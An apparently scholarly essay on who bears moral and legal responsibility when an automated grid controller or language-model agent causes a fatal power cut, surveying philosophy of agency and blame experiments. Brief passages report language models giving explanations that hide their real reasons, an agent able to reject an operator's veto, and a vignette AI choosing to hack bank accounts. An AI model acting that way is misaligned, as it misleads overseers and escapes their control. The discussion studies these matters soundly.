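Neither measure is a complete account of moral blame. Chockler and Halpern leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the first measure. They describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Each has degree 1/2, although the first person seems more responsible. Weighting their contributions by pounds would give 0.9 and 0.1, but nobody has a similar scale for comparing a skipped test with a careless glance.

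### When one objection is not enough

To avoid needless vetoes, a utility might set its controller to act unless two operators both press stop. Suppose neither does. For one operator's choice to matter, the other would have had to press stop. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

In a case devised by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, two people in separate rooms can prevent an explosion only if both press a button at the same moment. Neither bothers, and each can truthfully say that pressing would have made no difference, because the other did not press. If that excuses both, nobody is responsible for an explosion that two people could easily have prevented. Sartorio concludes that each is responsible for the explosion, although neither person's omission caused it. She argues that it was caused by their failure to press both buttons, and that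 each of them is responsible for that failure.

This is convincing as long as the other person was free to press. If the second button had been stuck, the first person would be like the man in the Sharks case, responsible for not trying but not for the death. Chockler and Halpern's formula can give 1/2 in both cases unless whoever applies it rules out a working button as too unrealistic, so the number depends on a moral judgement made beforehand.

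When two objections are needed, trusting a colleague to object increases an operator's blame for staying silent, whereas it reduces that blame when one objection is enough. If the operator expects the colleague to object with probability 0.7, there is a 0.7 chance that the operator's own objection would be decisive, which makes the degree of responsibility 1, and a 0.3 chance that the degree is only 1/2. The degree of blame is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.85. An operator who trusts a colleague to object therefore has more reason to object too.

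*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses clemency for death row prisoners, which in many US states requires the support of both the clemency board and the governor. Suppose both refuse and the executed prisoner turns out to have been innocent. Jiang and Naumov count someone as responsible only if they could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever anyone else did, so neither the board nor the governor is responsible. They add that both are responsible in another sense, which covers anyone whose action guaranteed the death. The prisoner's family would have good reason to prefer the second sense, because under the first, each party's refusal excuses the other.

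### Group decisions with no one responsible

Philosophers call it a responsibility void when a group's decision leads to an outcome for which no member is individually responsible. This differs from the gap Matthias described, since the usual examples don't involve learning machines. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of the launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles. The president authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the country needs to retaliate and the missiles stay in their silos, none of the three is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a launch alone.

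Two grid operators who can each veto a cut are in the same position as the two officers, except that they let the action go ahead by staying silent instead of turning a key. If a mistaken cut goes ahead, both are responsible under the definition. If one of them wrongly blocks a cut that the region needed, neither is responsible, because the other could have blocked it anyway. It is hard to believe that the operator who pressed the button isn't responsible. The definition helps identify who had the power to decide the outcome, but it's too narrow to determine who is to blame.

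Naumov and Tao prove that a group avoids such gaps only if its procedure is an "elected dictatorship", in which one person can settle the decision either way at some point, however it unfolds. Their example is a dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, so none is ever responsible, but the dean always is. For the same reason, a manager who refers awkward decisions to a panel of operators stays responsible if the manager could have decided each case personally. This reasoning does not cover a manager who set up the panel years ago and never sees the notices, because that manager could not have decided the cases.

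Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had reached a related result in 2018 for groups that vote on separate criteria. Suppose three operators vote on whether a line is overloaded and whether a district is safe to cut, and the cut goes ahead if a majority says yes to each question. The first says yes to both, the second only to the overload, and the third only to the district's safety. The power goes off although two of the three thought it shouldn't. The second operator helped decide one question and the third helped decide the other. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. According to Naumov and Tao, Braham and van Hees proved that such a group can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmentation only if one member is a dictator.

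Preventing shared responsibility also restricts how a group can make decisions. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider people who decide in turn and know what the others have done. They prove that only an elected dictatorship can ensure that no two members are ever responsible for the same outcome, and that in a group of two, one member must be an outright dictator.

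A lone grid operator who has received a notice passes this test, because the operator can let the cut happen or stop it. A single veto may look like a tidy solution because there would always be exactly one human to hold responsible at that moment. But an operator who cannot tell a mistaken notice from a sound one still has the excuse of ignorance. Naumov and Tao make the same point with the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short.

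Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, see an advantage in having several people or AI agents responsible for the same harm. If at least two could each have prevented every harmful outcome, a single faulty or malicious agent cannot cause one alone. They also prove that if a procedure can guarantee a given number of responsible agents, it needs no more than that number of agents in total. This is a good argument for a second veto, which protects the patient if one operator is asleep. But being able to step in doesn't mean that someone will. Darley and Latané's students could all have gone for help, and some did not.

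## The system: whether it takes part in intentional action

The six contributors to the fatal cut are all people or firms. The controller isn't on the list, although it picked the district and opened the breakers. Whether it belongs there depends partly on whether it acted as a person does or only operated as a fuse does. The answer could also change what the operator is responsible for. Miller holds that when people act together, each is responsible for the joint result as well as for their own part. If the operator and the controller cut the power together, an operator who let the minute run out would be responsible for the cut itself as well as for failing to stop it.

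### Three accounts of intentional action

In 1963, Donald Davidson distinguished intentional actions by their causes from things people do without meaning to, such as tripping, sneezing or waking the neighbours. A woman who flips a switch to light a room wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson called this desire and belief together her primary reason. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out Davidson's argument that the primary reason also causes the action.

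But the reason has to cause the action in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who plans to shake as a signal to a confederate. The plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he didn't shake intentionally. Philosophers disagree about how to rule out such cases, and some think it can't be done.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) explains intentional action through a question rather than a cause. An action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but "I didn't know I was doing that" shows that the question doesn't apply. Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to look. The same movement can be intentional under one description and not another. In her main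 example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he didn't know about the poison, he would be intentionally pumping water but not intentionally poisoning anyone.

Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans, which commit people in ways that mere desires don't. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday has settled the matter, won't reopen it without a reason, and has to work out how to get to the airport. The plan also rules out conflicting plans, such as having lunch in London that day.

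### Testing the grid controller

Whether the controller passes Davidson's test depends on how much it takes to have a belief or a desire. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. The belief that there is beer in the fridge, for example, is whatever state seeing beer there normally causes and, together with a wish for beer, leads someone to open the door. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, applies this view to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The program has states that represent the board, a state that aims at winning, and the capacity to choose moves that lead to a win. These match three conditions for agency that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out. The controller also meets them, since it represents the load on each line, aims to keep that load below a limit, and cuts power when it expects the load to exceed that limit.

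As Köhler points out, these conditions are easy to meet. Davidson required far more, because he thought that nobody could have a single belief on its own. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby give the example that someone can't intend to pour a cup of coffee without also believing that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. The controller has an entry for each district but nothing that represents homes, patients or oxygen, so Davidson would say that it has no beliefs and doesn't act. Strasser and Wilby object that this standard excludes infants and animals, even though they seem to do things on purpose without a full set of connected beliefs. This is a good reason to accept degrees of agency, but the controller would still be near the bottom of the scale.

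The controller does well on one part of Anscombe's test. It can produce a correct notice without observing the breakers, because the same calculation leads to both the notice and the cut. The notice gives the expected overload as the reason, but the controller can't answer an operator who asks why preventing the overload was worth a blackout. The operator would have to ask an engineer or a manager. This may not be decisive, since Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, and a cat stalking a bird can't answer questions either. But the cat shows what it is after by crouching, waiting and changing course when the bird moves, while the controller has only one way to respond to an overload.

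Applying Bratman's account would require looking inside the program. Suppose a second line starts to overload while the 60 seconds are running. The controller has something like a plan if it treats the pending cut as settled and works out what else it needs to do, but not if it recalculates everything each second and happens to get the same answer sixty times. Programmers can build either kind, and some have long designed software around beliefs, desires and intentions in roughly Bratman's sense.

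### An agent that gives reasons

Suppose the utility replaces the controller with an agent built on a language model. The agent explains in its notice which line is at risk and why it chose this district over the next one, and the operator can type a reply. If the operator objects that people there depend on home oxygen, the agent looks for another district.

This agent is a much better candidate for Davidson's test because it can connect power cuts with oxygen machines, patients and death. Philosophers can dispute whether these connections amount to beliefs, but the controller lacks them entirely. Causation is the harder problem, because Davidson requires that the person's reason really produced the action, and a language model can generate a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed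 two models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to pick the first option themselves, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. The utility could run a similar check by changing the sensor reading that a notice cites and seeing whether the agent still picks the same district.

The agent can also answer Anscombe's "Why?" and further questions about its answer. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, would call these answers a simulation of giving reasons. On their view, reasons get their meaning among conscious beings who recognise one another as conscious, and an AI system can't take part in this however good its answers are. But they mostly assume that AI systems lack consciousness, and it isn't obvious why consciousness should matter more here than the ability to defend a reason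 or give it up.

Their argument is more relevant to the operator. They imagine a man who uses AI to draw part of a picture and, when a friend asks why he shaded it that way, can only answer that the AI did it. An operator who lets a cut go ahead on trust is in a similar position, because the operator learns of the cut and the reason for it from a screen. Zhang and Varshney accept that people can act intentionally without knowing the whole plan. For example, a sailor hauling a rope in a storm can rely on the captain to know what it is for. The operator can likewise rely on engineers and managers to know what the controller is for, but none of them knows why it picked this district.

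Bratman's test is the easiest for the language-model agent to pass. Programs such as Claude Code already write out a plan, show it to the user, and revise it if the user objects. If the agent keeps its plan in memory and the plan shapes what it does next, the agent has an intention in roughly Bratman's functional sense, whether or not it is conscious.

### What acting together requires

Even if both the operator and the system act, they may not be acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A group of dancers might make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and since the movements are the same, the difference seems to lie in what the people intend.

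Bratman's explanation uses only the intentions of individuals. Two people share an intention to paint a house if they meet the following conditions:

- Each intends that they paint the house together.
- Each intends that they do so because both of them intend it, and by detailed plans that fit together. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple, they don't share the intention.
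- Each believes that they will succeed if both keep their intentions, and each would drop the intention if the other did.
- Both know all this, know that the other knows it, and so on. Philosophers call this common knowledge.

To act on the shared intention, they must also adjust to each other as they work.

The grid controller fails almost all of these. It records whether somebody has pressed stop, but it has no representation of the operator's plans, so it can't intend that those plans play any part. The language-model agent might do better while it is exchanging messages with the operator. But it couldn't establish common knowledge through silence alone, because it can't tell from silence whether the operator agrees or is asleep.

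### Miller's Analyst and Operator

Miller explains joint action in terms of a "collective end", an end that each participant has only because the other has it too. His example is a drone crew of two people, Analyst and Operator. Analyst studies video of a man who seems to be laying a roadside bomb, concludes that he is, and tells Operator, who fires the weapon and kills him. Operator would not fire without Analyst's finding, and Analyst would not pass it on without expecting Operator to fire. Their collective end is that the man die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb.

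Miller then replaces both people with robots. The robot Operator still fires only if the robot Analyst identifies a bomber. But the robot Analyst could identify the man whether or not anyone was going to fire, so only the Operator depends on the other robot. Each robot has its own programmed end, and the two ends are linked only by cause and effect. Miller adds that if engineers made each robot pull a trigger only once the other had done so, neither would ever start. One robot would have to control the other, whereas people could negotiate.

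Engineers could probably solve both problems. They could make the robot Analyst run only when the robot Operator was ready to fire. They could also have each robot signal that it was ready and then fire by a shared clock, as two people lifting a sofa count to three. Miller's stronger argument is that engineers give a machine its ends and that the machine can't pursue anything for its own sake. A soldier's ends also come from other people, through orders, but a soldier can ask whether an order is lawful and refuse it.

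The grid's operator and controller make a mixed pair. The operator wants the power cut if and only if the line is about to overload, and relies on the notice to know whether it is. The controller's action depends on whether a stop signal arrives, but not on why one doesn't. By Miller's standard, then, the operator isn't acting jointly with the controller.

The operator may still be acting jointly with the engineers, managers and other operators. They all want to keep the grid running with as few mistaken cuts as possible, and they rely on one another to do it. An operator who reads a notice and agrees with it takes part in that joint action and may share responsibility for the result with the others.

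### Less demanding kinds of cooperation

Bratman's conditions may be too strict even for people, since young children play together before they fully understand other minds. Strasser argues in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* that joint action may require only pursuing a goal and having certain social and cognitive abilities, such as anticipating what others will do and coordinating with them. Strasser and Wilby call this minimal joint action. The two sides needn't have equal abilities, so a person with full moral understanding can act together with a machine that has none.

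Strasser and Wilby recommend treating the machine in such a pair as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. That fits the grid controller, which may be better than any operator at choosing the district that will relieve a line, but can't evaluate whether relieving it is worth a patient's life. It fits language-model agents less well. Strasser and Wilby wrote that machines were unlikely to be able to evaluate ends in the near future. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, some agents detected that a program would harm patients and tried to fix it. The agents may only have been applying ends they learned in training, but people also learn most of their ends from others.

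Strasser and Wilby also suggest that people who can't predict a machine or keep up with it may deserve a smaller share of the responsibility. This is true of an operator who had no say in the arrangement, but not of a manager who chose the machine knowing that nobody could keep up with it. Their account of machines even suggests a larger share for managers, because if the machine has no part in choosing ends, then people chose all of them.

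*Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of interaction. A person and a machine coordinate if each takes the other into account while pursuing separate goals. If they share a goal that people set, they collaborate when people have anticipated everything the machine might do, and cooperate when people have not. Only beings with roughly equal standing can be social partners. The grid controller has learned its own rules for meeting a goal that people gave it, so it cooperates. Schmidt and Loidolt warn that calling a machine a partner can lead people to expect trustworthiness and respect for agreements, which it may lack.

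Other philosophers start from how people supervise the machine. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, ranks agents by what they can do. The simplest is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent follows rules as it pursues its goal. A supervised agent does this while being watched by someone who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm thinks today's automated cars and military robots are supervised agents in a collaboration led by people, so to decide who is responsible, we should ask which people start, supervise and manage the machine.

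Köhler agrees that these machines are supervised agents but denies that supervision makes them collaborators. People also supervise dogs and other animals they use for a purpose, and when such an animal hurts someone, its user can be responsible in the same way as the user of any other instrument. In the grid case, the operator looks like the controller's boss if the controller is a junior collaborator. But if the controller is an instrument, the best candidate for its user is the utility, which bought it, set it to act unless stopped, and hired the operator to watch it.

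List goes further than Nyholm in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject, as with the three operators who voted on separate questions. It is therefore an agent in its own right, though not a human one, and people routinely hold companies responsible. List argues that an AI system could also be responsible if it could make moral judgements and act on them. Where the stakes are high, he would allow autonomous systems only if they could do this or somebody had agreed to take on the liability. Miller points out that a company, unlike an AI system, consists partly of people whose actions make up what it does. Those people can feel ashamed of a decision and argue for changing it, but the controller contains no people who could do this.

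In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that an artefact isn't morally neutral, because its designers build their intentions into it and its users bring theirs when they use it. But it lacks the kind of intentions that would make it a moral agent. On this view, the fatal cut carried out a human decision to let the controller cut power without approval whenever it predicted an overload, although nobody intended this particular cut. One might object that the engineers never intended the rule the controller learned for predicting overloads. Johnson could answer that they intended the controller to act on whatever it learned. That seems right for the grid controller, and it explains why the cut wasn't simply an accident without treating the controller as a moral agent.

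The table applies these views to both systems.

| View | Grid controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Shares no intention with the operator | Might share one during an exchange of messages, but not through silence |
| Miller | Has only programmed ends | Has only programmed ends |
| Strasser and Wilby | Doubtful, since it doesn't anticipate what the operator will do | Can take part in minimal joint action |
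| Nyholm | Collaborates under supervision | Collaborates under supervision |
| Köhler | Instrument | Instrument, if supervision is all that makes it a partner |
| Johnson | Artefact that carries human intentions | Artefact that carries human intentions |

### The notice as an offer

If one colleague messages another, "I'll cut power to the district in a minute unless you object," and the other reads this and lets the minute pass, the two may have an agreement. For there to be one, the recipient's silence has to meet the conditions that apply to committee members. The sender has to meet some conditions too, and it's doubtful that the controller can meet those.

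The message must express an intention and not just a forecast. "I'm going to be sick" is usually a forecast, and "I'm going to take a walk" usually isn't. Anscombe separates the two by noting that people justify a forecast with evidence and an intention with a reason to act. She also compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him around the shop. If both lists include butter but the man buys margarine, the man made his mistake in shopping and the detective made his in writing the list. By this test, the notice is more like the shopping list. If it named one district and the power went off in another, the engineers would check the controller's switching before they corrected the notice. But the same is true of a washing machine display that shows a spin cycle is next, so the comparison doesn't show that the controller intends anything.

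An objection should also count as a reason. A colleague who hears one holds back because somebody objected, and may ask what is wrong, whereas the controller holds back because a circuit has closed, and would do the same if someone pressed the button by accident. The language-model agent could consider the objection, but it could then also reject it, which would be dangerous here. A veto has to work even then, so the operator needs a button that stops the agent without discussion, even if the two can also discuss the cut.

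According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert holds that people begin to act together when each openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed. On her view, nobody can then change or abandon the plan without the others' agreement. Some philosophers find that requirement too strict, but even a looser commitment gives people grounds for complaint. If a colleague promised the operator 60 seconds but cut the power after 30, the operator could demand an explanation and would trust the colleague less next time. If the controller did this, the operator would complain to the utility. The language-model agent could produce an apology, but it would mean little if the agent kept no record of it and its later conduct didn't change.

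Finally, the sender needs some reason to think that the message arrived. The controller's countdown runs whether or not anyone reads the notice, so the utility could add a key for operators to press when they have read one. The system would still act unless stopped, and pressing the key wouldn't count as approval, but the log would at least distinguish an operator who read the notice and didn't stop the system from one who wasn't there to read it.

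The notice makes more sense as a message from the utility. A bank's computer may notify customers by letter that their savings accounts will renew unless they write back by March 1. A customer who does nothing may have agreed to the renewal with the bank, but has not agreed to anything with the computer. Similarly, an operator who knowingly stays silent may have an agreement with the utility. If investigators wrote in an accident report that "the operator and the system" had decided on the cut together, they would leave out the utility, which made the offer.

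### Whether a system can deserve blame

People who deserve blame can usually understand why what they did was wrong. Miller argues that machines can only follow non-moral substitutes for moral rules. For example, engineers might program a weapon to shoot only at armed figures in uniforms of a certain colour with nobody else nearby. That rule could still allow it to shoot a soldier walking forward to surrender his rifle. A ban on cuts to districts with registered oxygen patients has the same weakness, because the controller could not recognise that an unregistered patient mattered just as much.

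A language-model agent can discuss the surrendering soldier and the unregistered patient. Miller would still deny that it recognises moral reasons as such, because he thinks moral properties can't be reduced to physical ones and a machine responds only to the physical. But people also learn that someone is surrendering from physical signs, such as raised hands, so this argument would also rule out people. A more useful test would be whether the agent acts on the reasons it gives, including when doing so makes its task harder or when nobody has mentioned the patient.

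*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* raises a different objection, that robots can't have the kind of autonomy moral responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. This would apply even to a machine that understood moral reasons perfectly. The objection has some force, since it would be odd for engineers to give an agent its values and then blame the agent for having them. But nobody chooses their own upbringing, and most people still hold adults responsible for what they do. Defenders of the objection therefore need to explain why engineering removes responsibility when upbringing doesn't. One difference might be that engineers control a robot's values more closely than parents control a child's, but engineers have less control over what a language model learns than over what an ordinary program does.

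Sparrow doubted that anyone could punish a machine in a way that mattered. Punishment can make wrongdoers suffer, deter them and others, or teach them to do better. As far as anyone knows, the controller can't suffer, and it doesn't fear being switched off. Engineers can correct it, but that is repair rather than punishment. A language-model agent may change its behaviour after criticism, then revert when the session ends. It is also unclear which system the family should blame. The utility might run several copies of the agent, and thousands of other customers might be using the same model for unrelated work. Retraining the model would change all of those systems, and if the utility deleted the copy in the control room, an identical one could replace it.

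### Legal personhood without a mind

The law can impose duties on something that has no mind. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and recombine. They would ask which responsibilities it is useful to give a particular AI system, rather than what the system is. One of their examples comes from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. Nobody thinks the ship is guilty, but it is in the harbour, while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017 because of its place in the lives of the local Māori people, which shows that personhood can also protect something.

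An AI agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then hurts someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court could seize the agent's money or shut down its software, as long as the agent had a registered identity that the court could trace. This requirement, called addressability, would also settle which copy of an agent was the defendant.

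The proposal makes good sense for an agent without an owner. The grid controller has one, and the family can already sue the utility. Making the controller a legal person could leave the family worse off if the utility gave it a small bank account and told victims to sue the controller. An arrested ship is valuable enough to sell, but a controller that has just caused a death might sell for very little. Legal personhood also wouldn't make the controller morally to blame, just as the arrested ship isn't to blame. Miller thinks the controller couldn't be guilty of a crime either, because crimes require intentions and it has only functional states, like those of an immune system.

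### The retribution gap

The family may want more than compensation. As Nyholm reports, John Danaher argues that people harmed by another agent tend to look for someone to punish, even if the agent is a robot. But a robot isn't a suitable target, and there may be no human fully responsible for what it did. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. Unlike a responsibility gap, it can occur when several people are somewhat to blame, if none of them deserves a punishment as severe as the family wants.

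A desire to punish doesn't mean that anyone deserves punishment. Someone who stubs a toe may want to kick the table. The desire is still dangerous, because people may act on it against whoever is easiest to find. In the grid case, that is the operator, whose silence is recorded in the log. Punishing the machine instead would spare the operator, and some people blame machines when researchers ask them. But if the utility held a ceremony to scrap the controller, the family might feel better for a while and might also stop asking who let the notices climb to 40 a shift.

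### Why an agent need not excuse anyone

Even if the controller did take part in an intentional action, it might not be to blame. Strasser and Wilby mention a parent and child acting together, where the one who makes the fatal mistake may not be morally responsible for it. Suppose a father asks his four-year-old to fetch the flour while they bake a cake for a neighbour, and she brings rat poison from the same cupboard. She acted intentionally and they were baking together, but she didn't understand the danger. If anyone is to blame for poisoning the neighbour, it is the father, who kept the poison there and didn't check what she brought.

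The example also shows that one participant's agency needn't reduce the blame another deserves. The father can't excuse himself by pointing out that his daughter chose the box. Matthias and Sparrow think that a machine's choices can excuse people in this way. But as Nyholm notes, unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, so any gap must come from the machine's being an agent, and whether there is one depends largely on what kind of agent the machine is.

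If the machine is a simple agent like the grid controller, the people who installed it should have planned for its choices, as they should with a guard dog. If it understood moral reasons and could freely refuse to act, its choice might sometimes relieve them of blame, just as a driver's decision to speed usually relieves the person who lent him the car. But then the machine itself could be blamed. Sparrow's argument depends on a machine between these two, independent enough to excuse its commander but unable to bear blame, and even child soldiers don't clearly fit that description.

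Language-model agents may end up in this middle ground, since they can discuss moral reasons but nobody knows how to hold them responsible. That still wouldn't excuse the utility's managers. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer is a fully responsible adult, and a manager who carelessly puts an unreliable person in charge of the breakers can be to blame for what that person does. The same is true of a manager who carelessly puts an unreliable agent in charge of them.

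## Experiments: whom people blame

Psychologists can study whether people would blame the grid operator for letting the minute run out, whether or not the operator deserves it. They usually have volunteers read a short story about an accident and rate how responsible each party is.

### In the loop or on it

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, compares the three loop arrangements. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system wrongly rates one patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which a nurse was in, on or out of the loop. They then rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

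Participants' ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board each stayed about the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop. All three changed when the nurse was out of the loop, and the nurse's changed most. Ratings of the system were about the same in every version.

The abstract reports these changes as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. For the nurse, *d* was above 1.39. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 92 percent of one group would lie beyond the other group's average. For the IT staff and the board, *d* was above 0.73, which corresponds to about 77 percent. Chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

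Showing that two arrangements make no difference is harder than showing that they do, because small experiments miss small effects. This experiment, with about 87 people per version, had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43 and could easily have missed one half that size. But a second experiment with 520 people found the same general pattern, so a large difference is unlikely. Participants may have considered only whether the nurse could have prevented the death. Approval and veto differ most when a supervisor is absent, unsure or overloaded, and a short story about one error may not make participants think of those situations.

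The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control, roughly that it responds to the reasons people care about and that somebody involved understands it. When it failed them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more but did not blame the nurse less. Whether the system met the conditions explained only about 2 percent of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 percent for the board, though the abstract calls the effect pronounced. If people judged the grid case similarly, evidence that the engineers had provided no independent gauge would lead them to blame the engineers more but, unfairly, not to blame the operator less.

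### An override that nobody can use

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people also blame someone more for an AI's mistake if that person could in theory have taken control, even if they lacked the time or ability to do so. Dinerstein describes their experiments in *The Illusion of Control* (2024). In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Participants who learned that the car had a manual mode condemned its owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Stories about a robot surgeon, a program that read X-rays and a stock-picking program gave similar results.

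But in the version with a manual mode, the car's owner had chosen not to use it, and participants may have blamed that choice rather than any failure to intervene in time. The grid operator made no such choice, so the result may not fully apply to that case. It still suggests that a manufacturer could reduce its own share of the blame by adding an override that hardly ever works. Buyers might even pay for it, since most of the 97 Americans in another of the experiments preferred a car with a manual mode, although it cost 10 percent more and the car drove better without it.

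### When the AI chooses the means

How people judge a machine's user also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five studies of this with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm on separate scales from 0 to 100. The researchers varied who chose the goal and the means, then swapped the roles of the person and the AI.

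| Story | Person's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells a person to hack banks, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, and the person chooses to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

When the person ordered the hacking, the gap between the two blame scores was 0.96 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. When the AI chose to hack, the gap was about half as large and in the opposite direction. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference.

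Participants blamed a person who followed an AI's orders far more than they blamed an AI that followed a person's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to do otherwise. The distinction is reasonable, since a person can refuse a criminal order.

The fourth study added a developer who had either released the AI despite finding in tests that it could attack banks, or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. They rated the user lower than participants in the earlier study had, but rated the AI about the same.

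In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. The user had done the same thing in both stories, and participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. The two groups came from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop.

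The grid controller is most like the AI in the table's second row, because people set its goal and it chooses the district. But we can infer little about the grid case from the blame scores, because a mistaken power cut differs from a bank robbery and the operator's job is to catch mistakes. The result about the two-part AI is more relevant, because a lawyer might be able to make the operator look less blameworthy just by describing the controller as a sensor module, a prediction module and a switching module.

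### When jurors cannot blame the AI

American courts don't treat an AI system as a legal person, so jurors who blame one have to assign its share of the fault to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each to find out who gets that share. In one case, an AI system deletes business data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

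The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault among the other three. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors started with the same percentages but revised them differently.

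| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, revised | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, revised | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, revised | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had. Juror C gave the deployer less blame than before and the victim much more. If a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, B and C both shifted blame to the wrong parties. By that standard, jurors did the same in 73 percent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion, B shifted no blame to the wrong parties, and the figure falls to 27 percent.

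The lower figure is a better guide to how jurors think, because B's view of the three parties relative to each other didn't change. But the victim loses money either way. If the loss is $100,000 and the court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, B's revision costs the victim $2,000 and C's costs $15,000. Some of the changes may just reflect jurors' inconsistency, since no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list.

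In the grid case, jurors who first blamed the controller might shift its share of the blame to the utility, to the operator, or to the patient for not having a spare oxygen cylinder.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their verdicts to get a result they want. In some US states, for example, a victim who bears half the fault gets nothing. Jurors who learned of a rule with such a threshold moved a share of fault across the threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 for jurors who had not learned of the rule. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49 but kept almost the same explanation.

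### Why the results point both ways

Earlier experiments on driving seem to conflict on whether people blame humans or machines more. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, used stories in which one driver controls a car, another monitors it, and the car kills a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the driver in control made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed an automated driver more than a human one for the same mistakes. One of their studies had 198 participants and another had 317, and each participant judged several crashes.

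These results are compatible, because the cars in Franklin and colleagues' stories had only one driver. In one of Awad and Levine's studies, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 76 out of 100 when it drove alone, but 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. Adding a human supervisor therefore seems to reduce the blame placed on the machine, or on the company behind it.

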